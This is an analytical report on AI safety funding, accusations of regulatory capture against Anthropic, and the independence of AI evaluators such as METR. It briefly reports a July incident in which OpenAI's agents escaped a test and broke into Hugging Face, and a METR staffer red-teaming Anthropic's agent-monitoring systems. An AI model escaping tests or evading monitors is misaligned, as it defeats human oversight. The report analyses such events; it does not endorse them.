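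Raji complained that this loose alliance had far less money and organisation than Open Philanthropy's grantees. That disparity could be real and unfair even if it did not harm any bill. The $500 million that the Humanity AI foundations promised in 2025 should reduce it, since their priorities are closer to hers.

The funding of AI safety advocates has no bearing on whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Venkatasubramanian also asked what the basis for such claims was and how likely they were to come true. AI safety advocates need to answer those questions regardless of who funds them.

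### Who would gain from licensing

The critics also thought that Open Philanthropy's grantees were promoting a policy that would enrich large AI companies. Raji said that a licensing system would entrench the few companies that could cope with it. Levine disagreed, arguing that rules aimed at the most capable models would impose costs on companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic but spare start-ups and independent researchers, who build less dangerous systems.

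Levine and Raji were thinking about different competitors. Suppose that a licence costs $5 million and that only models costing more than $100 million to train need one. A start-up with a $20 million model pays nothing and gains a small advantage over the large companies, as Levine said. A challenger that spends $110 million on its first large model pays an extra 4.5 per cent of its training cost, while a leading company with a $1 billion model pays only 0.5 per cent. The rule therefore protects the leaders from the companies most likely to catch up with them, which was Raji's concern. A regulator that could refuse or delay licences might protect the leaders much more.

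The leading companies also disagreed about licensing. Sam Altman of OpenAI had urged Congress to adopt it, while Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed it in June 2023 because it "looks like picking winners". Matheny and Paul Scharre, who worked at another think tank with Open Philanthropy grants, both recommended licensing to Congress that year. If their funding was meant to serve Anthropic, it funded advocacy for a policy that Clark publicly opposed.

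### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described how people with moral and commercial motives can support the same law. His example was the ban on Sunday alcohol sales in parts of the United States. Baptists supported the ban because they disapproved of drinking. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, benefited because their legal competitors couldn't sell that day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the law, so the bootleggers never had to argue for it in public.

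The Baptists and the bootleggers don't have to cooperate or even like each other. The Baptists can be completely sincere, and they can be right about the harm alcohol does. Someone who calls AI safety advocates "Baptists" has therefore conceded that the advocates mean what they say.

Yandle's model is most useful for examining the details of a law. Bootleggers want a ban on selling alcohol on Sundays, but they would lose their customers if the law also stopped people from drinking it. In AI policy, the equivalent would be a provision that burdens a company's rivals and does little for safety. Critics who suspect a company of acting like a bootlegger should look for such provisions in the bills it supports.

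### The capture charge against Anthropic

In October 2025 Clark wrote on X that AI was a "real and mysterious creature". David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also said the company was "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that was damaging start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

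Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later, in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025), Amodei praised Vice President JD Vance's recent comments on AI. He wrote that AI's effects should be a matter of "policy over politics", as quoted in Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025). This agreement doesn't answer the charge of regulatory capture, because a company can agree with the administration and still want rules that hurt competitors.

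Sacks repeated the accusation in August 2026. According to Fortune (2026), he argues that Anthropic uses fear to get strict rules that only it can easily follow, which would eliminate start-ups and open-source models. The next month, according to Dossier, a newsletter hostile to AI safety advocates, Vance suggested that the large developers' requests for regulation might be a "Trojan horse" to protect them from competition. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, argued more mildly that "a modicum of skepticism" was fair when someone with so much money at stake called for aggressive regulation.

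The Examiner's version is hard to dispute. Amodei has a conflict of interest when he tells legislators how dangerous AI is, because he is asking them to trust his judgement about something they can't easily check, and his company's value depends on what they do next. Sacks makes the much stronger claim that the rules would hurt Anthropic's rivals more than Anthropic, and that the company issues warnings for this reason.

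The effect on rivals depends on what each rule says. SB 1047 covered only models trained with more than $100 million of computing power. SB 53, a California law that Anthropic endorsed in 2025, puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Most start-ups fall well below both thresholds, so these bills are poor examples of what Sacks describes. His argument is stronger for open models, which anyone can download and modify. A law that made developers responsible for later misuse would be harder on a company that releases open models than on Anthropic, which keeps control of its own.

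The slowdown that Amodei proposed in September 2026 could also help companies that are already ahead, and Dossier accuses them of trying to stop others from catching up. But Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also called for slower development. They compete with Anthropic and would be unlikely to support a plan to drive them out of the market. The leading developers might all gain at the expense of newcomers, but that would be an accusation of forming a cartel, which Anthropic's alleged fear-mongering does little to explain.

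There is also evidence that warnings cost Anthropic money. Another critic in the Fortune article complained that Amodei had turned the public against AI and fed opposition to data centres, which made business difficult for AI companies. To the extent that this is true, the warnings hurt Anthropic too and make less sense as marketing. Curi and Caputo (2026) report in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* that the administration's hostility worries investors as Anthropic prepares to sell shares to the public. The company had already angered officials in February 2026 by refusing to lift its restrictions on using its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that act without human intervention. A company might accept losses like these in exchange for favourable rules later, but it would be taking a large risk for an uncertain reward.

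Employees who resign from AI companies have less to gain from regulatory capture, which would benefit their former employers, so it is an unlikely motive for them. Robert O'Callahan said that he enjoyed his work on AI chips at Google but left because he thought AI was already progressing too fast. Daniel Kokotajlo gave up his OpenAI equity, and Jacob Coxon left Anthropic. These former employees may have gained attention or new careers, and they may be wrong about the danger of AI.

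thezvi adds that AI companies, Anthropic especially, discourage current employees from talking publicly about extinction, which they wouldn't do if the warnings were marketing. This is a reasonable point but not a decisive one, because companies often want to control even a message that they like.

The motive therefore remains unproven. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, called Sacks's claim convenient for people who want AI to develop as fast as possible. That is true, and Sacks had AI investments of his own, but his argument about start-ups should be judged on the content of the rules, just as Amodei's warnings should be judged on the evidence about AI.

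### The network accusation

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who criticises media coverage of AI risk, has catalogued AI safety organisations and their donors under the title "AI Existential Risk Industrial Complex". Sacks speaks of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of groups tied to effective altruism that push for tougher regulation, according to AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). Such catalogues are useful for showing that a few donors pay for much of the field, but they can't show that the donors decide what the groups conclude.

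Trump administration officials took up the accusation days after Amodei's essay on slowing down. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) dates the start of their attacks on effective altruism to the week of 15 September. The Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the department's research chief, Emil Michael, called the ideology "dangerous". On 17 September, *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) accused Anthropic's allies of backing supposedly independent organisations, including the Tarbell Center, which funds journalists.

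A memo then circulated in the White House. Curi and Caputo, who obtained it, report that a political adviser to Trump from outside the White House wrote it. The memo claims that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and prefers "shrimp over families". It lists Dario and Daniela Amodei among the people who built the network and calls their ties to it "the Anthropic knot". It also brings up abortion, veganism and rights for digital minds, but doesn't directly connect any of these to Dario Amodei.

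Most of the memo is an attempt to poison the well. It brings up veganism, which some readers dislike but which has no bearing on whether AI agents can escape human control. The family ties are real and more relevant. Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Open Philanthropy, is married to Daniela Amodei and, according to AFP's *Effective Altruism*, once shared a home with her brother. Readers have good reason to want those ties disclosed when Open Philanthropy's former grantees praise Anthropic, or when Anthropic praises them.

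Critics on the left allege a different conspiracy. *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (Gyauch-Lewis, 2026) argues that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement because it justified hoarding wealth and building an oligarchy. The memo's author instead considers the movement a threat to Trump's agenda, and knowing who the donors are doesn't settle which of the two is right.

### From an open letter to Anthropic in five links

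The Stanford Review, a student newspaper, published the most elaborate version of the network accusation in October 2026. It alleged a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown. According to the Review, effective altruists exploited a July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, then an open letter called Pacing the Frontier, and finally Coxon's resignation.

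The Review treats funding, acquaintance and control as if they were the same. Funding can make the recipient reluctant to offend the donor. People can be acquainted through a job, a marriage or an online forum. Control means that one party can decide what another does, for example by appointing its director or approving its reports. The kind of premeditated effort the Review alleges requires control, or at least an agreement to act together.

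One of its chains runs from the open letter to Anthropic:

| Link, according to the Review | Kind of connection | How far it supports the accusation |
|---|---|---|
| A nonprofit called Guidelight AI Standards gave organisational support to the letter, which 1,300 employees of AI developers signed | Practical help | The letter acknowledged the help, so nobody concealed it |
| Steven Adler founded Guidelight | Control of Guidelight | He could direct Guidelight, but this doesn't show that anyone directed him |
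| Adler gave money to Jobs and Democracy PAC on 22 April | Funding | The money went from Adler to the PAC, so it gave the PAC no hold over him |
| The PAC gets most of its money from Public First | Funding | This fits Public First's structure, which includes a super PAC for each party |
| Anthropic is Public First's main funder | Funding | Anthropic gave $40 million, on the condition that none of it be used to influence elections |

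Anyone can check Adler's donation in the PAC's FEC filings. Even if every link in this chain is accurate, none of the money goes from Anthropic to Adler or Guidelight. Adler and Anthropic both supported groups that favour stricter AI rules, as supporters of such rules would be expected to do. The Review says that Guidelight is separate from Anthropic and the other developers.

The Review's other links vary in quality. Guidelight's other leader, Page Hedley, was a director at Longview Philanthropy from 2024 to 2025. The Review notes that Longview received $17.9 million from Sam Bankman-Fried's foundation, but Hedley took the job after Bankman-Fried's company collapsed in 2022. The Review also says that Jaan Tallinn founded and leads both the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute, which support Encode AI, the other nonprofit behind the letter. But Tallinn founded the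 institute with several other people, and most of its wealth came from Vitalik Buterin, so presenting both donors as Tallinn's is misleading.

A link between Coefficient Giving and Redwood Research is better supported. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Redwood, a nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face incident with the evaluator METR, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Readers of Redwood's findings should know about this dependence. Stan also reports that the next wave of AI safety funding depends on two AI companies' stock-market listings. AI safety groups that call for a slowdown may therefore be reducing their own future income, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they do it for the money.

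Many of the Review's remaining links are social ties, including accounts on the Effective Altruism Forum, a marriage and a former romance. People in a small field tend to know each other whether or not they are coordinating, so these ties are weak evidence of a plan.

The same method can also link one person to opposing networks. The Review counts Representative Jay Obernolte among the politicians with ties to Anthropic because the company tops his list of contributors, but Leading the Future, which wants lighter regulation, also backed him.

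The Review's best evidence of coordination is the publicity around Coxon's resignation. The Wall Street Journal published an interview with him 18 minutes before he announced the resignation on X, using an account less than a week old. Three accounts reposted him within 15 minutes, including those of Kokotajlo and Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel. Coxon or someone helping him had clearly planned the announcement. But people who resign in protest often arrange an interview beforehand, and planning one is very different from orchestrating two months of events that began with a security failure at OpenAI. The Review concedes that the proposed slowdown "could very well serve to mitigate existential risk".

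Politico's older investigation contains better evidence of a structural tie than anything in the Review's chain. In 2023 an Open Philanthropy officer sat on Anthropic's board, and the head of RAND, who was spending Open Philanthropy's grants, served on the trust that helps choose that board. Both men had a formal say in how Anthropic was run. But the board seat gave Open Philanthropy no control over RAND's research, and RAND recommended licensing although Clark opposed it.

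### How effective altruists answered

The memo calls the philosopher Peter Singer an important intellectual forerunner of effective altruism. Singer replied that it exaggerated his importance and dug up his controversial views on unrelated subjects. In *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, he cites a 2024 survey of about 1,850 people who identified with the movement. Sixty-one per cent would have put its resources into reducing the present suffering of people and animals, and 35 per cent preferred long-term causes, which then included AI safety. Singer says he has often criticised the movement for paying too much attention to the risk of extinction from AI. He adds that people inside and outside the movement have since become much more concerned about AI.

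Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP that it would be false to equate effective altruism with AI safety, and that global health and development have received much more of the movement's money for many years. This is a good answer to the claim that effective altruists care only about AI. It doesn't address the concern that AI safety groups depend on a few donors, because a small share of a very large fortune can still dominate the funding of a small field.

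Effective altruists also point out that the movement has no leader or spokesperson. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who runs Giving What We Can, thinks this is good, although it means that "sometimes the story doesn't get told". The lack of a leader makes central control less likely, but a large funder can still influence such a movement by choosing whom to support.

Anthropic has mostly tried to distance itself from effective altruism. Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025 that she did not identify with the term, and the philosopher Amanda Askell, an early employee, said that effective altruism was "not a theme of the organization". These denials do little to answer a charge of conflict of interest, because a marriage or an investment creates the same conflict whatever the people involved call themselves.

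### Official inquiries

No congressional committee or federal agency appears to have opened an inquiry into the main funders of AI safety work between September and December 2026. The closest step came on 22 September, when two Republican committee chairmen, Jason Smith and John Moolenaar, asked the Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service to investigate tax-exempt groups that oppose data centres and have ties to Neville Roy Singham, a billionaire based in Shanghai (RedState, *Congress Follows the Money Behind Anti-Data Center Push*, 2026). The chairmen said his network used shell companies and a donor-advised fund (a charitable account that can conceal the donor) to send $278 million to advocacy groups in the United States.

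Other official inquiries concern the AI companies themselves. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating Anthropic and OpenAI over hacking incidents and loss of control of their models, according to thezvi. In May 2026 the House Oversight Committee began looking into whether Altman's private investments conflicted with his duties at OpenAI, according to Hindustan Times' *Sam Altman’s Business Dealings Under GOP Scrutiny Ahead of OpenAI’s IPO*. So far it is OpenAI that has tried to force some of its critics to name their funders, through subpoenas in its own litigation.

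An inquiry like the one Smith and Moolenaar want could easily extend to AI safety groups. They asked whether donor-advised funds had hidden the source of foreign money. Horizon has received millions of dollars through such a fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, according to the Washington Examiner. That alone doesn't suggest the money is foreign, since many wealthy Americans in the technology industry give through the same foundation. Smith and Moolenaar will lose their chairmanships when Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, but the Treasury and the IRS could still act on their request.

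## Whether AI evaluators are independent of the companies they check

Third-party evaluators are outside organisations that test AI models or check a developer's safety practices. In September 2026 six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). There are no uniform rules for these evaluations, and NPR describes a lopsided power dynamic between the companies and the people who assess them. Evaluators' funding matters because they see unreleased models and internal records that the public can't, so readers have to take much of what they report on trust.

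### What METR does and who pays for it

Most of the dispute has been about METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley. It is known for measuring the length of tasks that AI agents can complete on their own, based on how long the tasks would take a person. According to the Argentine news site El Destape, it began as a team at the Alignment Research Center, which the former OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano ran. Beth Barnes, who had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, led the team and still runs METR, which became a separate organisation in 2023.

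METR's website lists several reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, which are the company's own accounts of the dangers its models pose. One METR employee also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and found new weaknesses. METR has investigated serious incidents at AI companies as well. It used to play down this side of its work. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it asked people not to think of it as having "audited" GPT-4 or Claude, because its early tests of them were only "informal pilots".

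METR is funded by donations, and in August 2026 it reported raising $71 million in six months. According to El Destape, METR's funders include the Sijbrandij Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, the Pew Charitable Trusts and groups linked to effective altruism. METR does not accept money from the companies whose models it evaluates or from their employees.

METR does accept model access and free tokens from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Tokens are the units of text by which companies measure and sell the use of a model. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR isn't financially independent, because the tokens are worth millions of dollars. METR can't pay salaries in tokens, but they do save it a large expense. It could answer this objection by paying the normal price, but it would still need a company's permission to test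 unreleased models, which aren't for sale. Its dependence on companies for access is therefore probably more serious.

### Amodei's proposal and Anthropic's terms

In his essay of 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed that every leading AI company give "ongoing, employee-like access" to embedded evaluators, such as METR. The evaluators would check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both how it trains its models and the finished products. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. He said Anthropic would start without waiting for its competitors.

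The details took longer to agree. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets. Anthropic then became more flexible and announced its terms on 15 October.

Six METR employees now have Anthropic hardware, office space at the company and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and safety practices. It can insist on narrowly defined redactions, but METR may question these in public as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

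Other evaluators get less. Reuters describes three tiers:

| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic can redact and evaluators can object publicly | None named |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Much the same as the second tier | METR |

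An organisation can be called an "independent evaluator" and still need permission from the company it evaluates to publish anything. Anthropic says it may give SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after its current review.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also says that an independent evaluator shouldn't hold equity in the company it evaluates or depend on that company financially or operationally. Refusing cash helps METR meet the financial condition. It is less clear that METR meets the operational one, since it can't do this work without Anthropic's systems.

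Accenture, a consulting firm that is also evaluating Anthropic's models, has a more direct financial tie to the company. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay Accenture, although Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), both companies say they expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI. It may be too large to depend on Anthropic, but its financial interests are still a greater reason for concern than METR's.

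### Two reviews under the older terms

METR's most recent published reviews of Anthropic began before the October terms, so they can't be used to test those terms, but they show how much a company can control even when an evaluator refuses its money.

METR published a short review of part of Anthropic's August risk report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The review discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed its publication or redacted any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and METR kept all its conclusions after reading Anthropic's comments. But even unused, these rights could have made the reviewers more cautious, and readers can't tell whether they did.

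The second, published on 5 November, examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR saw sensitive internal data and interviewed staff. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that METR had complete independence to reach its own conclusions, but also that "we redacted a lot", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others to go faster. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR as saying that the redactions removed some of the findings that had most influenced its conclusions about risk. McCandlish's reasons may be good, but readers can't check METR's conclusions about risk and have to rely on its judgement.

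### Kevin Bass's argument, link by link

Two days after Amodei's essay, Substack author Kevin Bass (kevinnbass on X, 2026) wrote that METR was "on Anthropic's payroll" and called for a congressional investigation. The post soon had nearly 5 million views, according to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*, which repeated the claims without checking them.

Bass argues that Dustin Moskovitz put his Anthropic shares into his foundation, Good Ventures, and that Good Ventures pays for most of the organisations that fund METR. If Anthropic failed, those organisations would fail too, so METR can't afford to harm Anthropic. (He also says that the same money pays for frightening journalism about AI, which is part of the wider network accusation.)

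There is good evidence that Moskovitz's Anthropic shares went to a foundation. According to Protos, Forbes reported that he and Cari Tuna moved a stake into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025. Responding to criticism, Moskovitz said the shares are "entirely in our foundation — no personal benefit". Forbes didn't name the vehicle, and the latest available tax filing from Good Ventures groups private investments into general categories, so it doesn't mention Anthropic. Moskovitz's reply makes Good Ventures the likely owner, but public records don't confirm it.

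Bass exaggerates the size of the stake. Forbes estimated it at up to 0.8 per cent of Anthropic, which raised money in May 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion:

0.008 × $965 billion = $7.72 billion.

This is the most the stake could have been worth at that valuation, but Bass values it at "more than $7.7 billion" and says it makes up most of the foundation's portfolio. The filing shows $10.1 billion in assets. If the filing dates from before the shares rose and the other assets have kept their value, even a $7.7 billion stake would be only about 43 to 45 per cent of the total.

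The next step in the argument, from Good Ventures to the organisations it funds, is sound. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, replied that the shares did not go to Coefficient, which is legally separate. That is a fair correction, but it weakens the argument only slightly, because Good Ventures still pays for most of Coefficient's grants.

The funding link is weakest for METR. Coefficient once funded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began. Gyges, who is as critical of METR as Bass is, thinks METR has mostly cut that tie, except for $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient had funded. Gyges suspects there was an understanding that the money would end up at METR, but admits to having no proof. If the RAND grant is part of the $71 million that METR announced, it makes up about 14 per cent of that total.

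METR doesn't appear to have answered Bass directly. In its conflict-of-interest policy, quoted by Protos, METR says it has never taken payment for an assessment that identifies a company and "strives to be supported by broad and independent funders". That contradicts Bass's claim about a payroll, but not his claim about indirect dependence. METR's funders could raise similar questions about other companies. Schmidt Sciences, for example, is the philanthropy of Eric Schmidt, who made his fortune at Google, and METR also evaluates Google's models.

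### Whose incentive the money shows

If Anthropic lost a tenth of its value, a $7.72 billion stake would fall by $772 million. The foundation, not Moskovitz, would bear this loss, so it has a financial reason to want Anthropic to succeed.

METR would share that incentive only if several other things were true. Its findings would have to be able to change Anthropic's valuation, and the foundation would have to cut its grants in response. Those cuts would have to reach METR through Coefficient or RAND, without other donors making up the difference. METR's staff would also have to expect all this and care enough to change what they write.

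Suppose the foundation gives away 5 per cent of its assets each year and 1 per cent of those grants reaches METR. (The 1 per cent is invented, since the true share is unknown.) A loss of $772 million would reduce the foundation's grants by $38.6 million a year and METR's income by $386,000. METR raised about 180 times that amount in six months, so on these figures an unfavourable report about Anthropic would cost it very little.

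Bass's argument is more plausible as a claim about expectations. People who work on AI safety know that much of the field's future funding depends on the price of AI companies' shares. An evaluator who hopes to start a new organisation in two years might not want that price to fall, even if a fall would leave METR's current budget unchanged. But almost everyone in the field has this incentive, and it is far weaker than the incentive of being on an AI company's payroll.

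METR does not appear to be protecting Anthropic in its findings. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR had read the private version of the same report, which was less certain. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private figures and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The November assessment concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy.

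METR published this assessment while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. The assessment doesn't clearly go against Anthropic's interests, because some investors may be pleased to hear that a company is improving its products faster, and McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions. Bass could also argue that alarming reports help Anthropic, since he thinks fear of AI creates hype and leads to regulation that suits the company. Nothing METR publishes could then count against his theory, because he would take a reassuring report as evidence that METR is protecting Anthropic and an alarming one as evidence that it is advertising for Anthropic.

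### Friends, future jobs and access

The better criticisms of METR concern its staff's personal ties to AI companies rather than Moskovitz's shares. Gyges quotes METR's own admission that some of its staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies". METR also works out of Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some AI company staff. These ties are easier to establish than the financial links, and they are more likely to affect someone's work. An evaluator who writes a harsh report may see the people she criticised at lunch the next day, while the report's effect on a foundation's portfolio is remote.

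Gyges says an accountant who had lived with or dated the people she was auditing would usually have a conflict of interest. In 2016 Ernst & Young agreed to pay $9.3 million to settle charges by the US Securities and Exchange Commission over audit partners who had become too close to executives at two clients. In its admission, METR doesn't say how close its staff's ties are, or whether people with such ties work on reviews of their friends' employers. METR could answer much of this criticism by publishing that information for each review.

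Gyges also thinks METR, with about 35 employees, is far too small to watch a company that employs thousands. This is a problem of capacity rather than independence, although a small team has to rely more on the company to tell it where to look.

The second kind of tie is the prospect of a job. Joe Bak-Coleman, who led the study of industry ties in social media research, has written two critical posts about evaluators. One of them, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), traces how staff move between AI companies, philanthropies and evaluators. For example, Page Hedley of Guidelight had worked for both OpenAI and Longview Philanthropy. Guidelight belongs to the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators. Many people learned how to test advanced AI by working at the companies that build it, so a ban on former employees would exclude some of the best evaluators. Barring them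 from evaluating their old employer for a time would be more reasonable.

A possible future job is a greater concern than a past one, because the evaluator still has something to gain. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, notes that someone who worked on METR's November assessment was in talks with Anthropic about a job. His source is the assessment's own disclosures, so METR didn't hide it. But under METR's policy, the test for such cases is whether "a reasonable person not affiliated with METR" would trust the assessment materially less after reading the full details. Most people would probably trust that person's contribution less. How much this should lower their trust in the whole assessment depends on what the person did and whether colleagues without such prospects checked that work.

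Bak-Coleman also asks how people would feel if the companies were BP and Shell and the evaluators had a name like "Cleaner Futures". Like the tobacco comparison, this one relies on distrust that readers already have, but putting a nonprofit between a company's investors and its evaluators doesn't remove the investors' interest.

The third problem is that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access. Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors fails here, because supervisors have legal powers and a bank can't send them away for writing an unwelcome report, while METR works under an agreement with the company. Protos reports that the agreement Anthropic announced in September was for eight weeks. If Anthropic refused to renew it, METR would lose no fee, but it could no longer do work that its staff and donors consider important. Gyges goes too far in calling the comparison a "malicious lie", since Amodei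 may have meant only that the evaluators would work inside the company.

### AEF-1 and the rules for financial auditors

Shortly after Amodei's essay, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories want AI companies to use evaluators that the companies don't own or govern and that have no other significant business with them. They also want evaluators to be protected against retaliation, including through funding that would continue after an unflattering report. They cite the Forum's AEF-1 standard, whose checklist METR has used, as an example of more detailed terms.

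US rules for financial auditors are much older and come mainly from the SEC and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The SEC's general test is whether a reasonable investor who knew all the facts would think the auditor could judge impartially. METR's test is very similar. The SEC also imposes outright bans, whereas the clauses of AEF-1 that Bak-Coleman criticises mostly call for disclosure.

| Subject | AEF-1 or the Forum's letter | US rules for auditors of public companies |
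|---|---|---|
| Control | The company under evaluation must not control the evaluator (§2.2). AEF-1 doesn't expressly ban control by a competitor | A client may not invest in its audit firm. The general test covers a competitor |
| Shares | Evaluators must clearly disclose potential conflicts (§2.4), including a competitor's stake in the evaluator (§2.4(3)) | Nobody on the audit team may own shares in the client, nor may their spouses or dependants |
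| Jobs | Evaluators must state whether staff work for the company or a direct competitor at the same time (§2.4(5)) | Former employees of the client may not audit any period when they worked there. An auditor who is considering a job with the client must leave the audit |
| Payment | No payment that depends on the findings (letter) | The same ban, but the client pays the auditor |
| Dismissal | Protection against retaliation (letter) | A client may dismiss its auditor, but must announce this, report any recent disagreements and hire another |

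The largest gap concerns jobs. The METR evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic could truthfully answer "no" to the AEF-1 question about simultaneous employment, but the accounting profession's code would have required an auditor in the same position to step aside. Bak-Coleman also mentions Luke Hewitt, who consulted for OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion and contributed to its published safety report on GPT-4o. Hewitt later co-wrote an evaluation of GPT-4o for the nonprofit Transluce. Scientific journals usually ask about past competing interests as well as current ones, and *PNAS* asks for those from the previous four years.

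Bak-Coleman uses Goodfire to illustrate the gap in AEF-1's rules on competitors. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and OpenAI named Goodfire as an embedded assessor in November 2026. If Anthropic still holds the shares, AEF-1 requires Goodfire to disclose them but doesn't bar it from assessing OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. There is no evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire. Under the medical guidelines that Bak-Coleman cites, an expert with ties to a competitor may join the discussion but may not vote on recommendations that affect the competitor.

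Some of his complaints would also apply to the auditing rules. He thinks AEF-1 is too lenient about relatives, and gives the example of an evaluator whose sister owns shares in the company. The SEC's ban on shareholding covers spouses and dependants, but generally not a sister with a small stake.

The rule on dismissal probably does the most to protect auditors. A company that dismisses its auditor after a dispute still needs an audit, and investors will learn about the dispute. An AI company that ends an evaluator's access has no comparable legal duty to explain why or to admit another one, though an evaluator such as METR can say publicly that its access has ended.

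Auditors paid by the companies they check face pressure to give favorable results, which METR avoids by refusing company money. Scholl's *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* warns against copying this payment system from credit ratings. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate packages of loans, and could go to a more compliant competitor if an agency was reluctant to give the top rating. Even when evaluators refuse company money, AI companies can still choose which ones to let in.

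Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls philanthropic funding for AI evaluation unpredictable and insufficient, and proposes that the leading companies pay into a common fund. This would prevent any single company from punishing an evaluator by withholding payment. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would bring the founding members together and provide the first money. Unless someone outside the industry decided which evaluators received funding, the companies would still collectively choose who evaluates them.

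## Hidden donors and forced disclosure

People can't take a speaker's funding into account unless they know who the funder is. Groups on both sides of the AI debate have kept funders' names from the public, and in 2025 OpenAI used a lawsuit to demand information about who funded its critics. The public has a good claim to some of this information. But demanding donors' names can also be a way to pressure critics, and US courts have protected donors for that reason since the 1950s.

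### How a donor's name disappears

Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) group, can keep its donors' names private, but it gives money to three super PACs that can't: Public First (nonpartisan), Jobs and Democracy (for Democrats) and Defending Our Values (for Republicans). Suppose someone wants to put $1 million into an election anonymously:

1. The donor gives $1 million to Public First Action. No public filing names the donor.
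2. Public First Action gives $1 million to Defending Our Values.
3. Defending Our Values reports the gift to the FEC, with Public First Action as the source.
4. Defending Our Values buys advertisements for a Republican candidate. A voter who looks up who paid for them finds the nonprofit's name and can go no further.

The donor can still tell the candidate about the gift, so the voters may be the only people who don't know.

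People who know a donor's name can still be misled if they don't know the conditions on the gift. Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026, and most people assumed the money would pay for campaigning. Birnbaum's *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety* presented it as help against Leading the Future in congressional races. Two months later Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, asked Anthropic whether the gift complied with the law against political contributions by government contractors. Anthropic then disclosed for the first time that it had barred any use of the money to influence federal elections, according to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*. Neither Anthropic nor Public First Action had corrected the earlier reports. Transformer thinks the mistake probably helped Public First, because the group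 seemed to have a rich company behind its campaigning.

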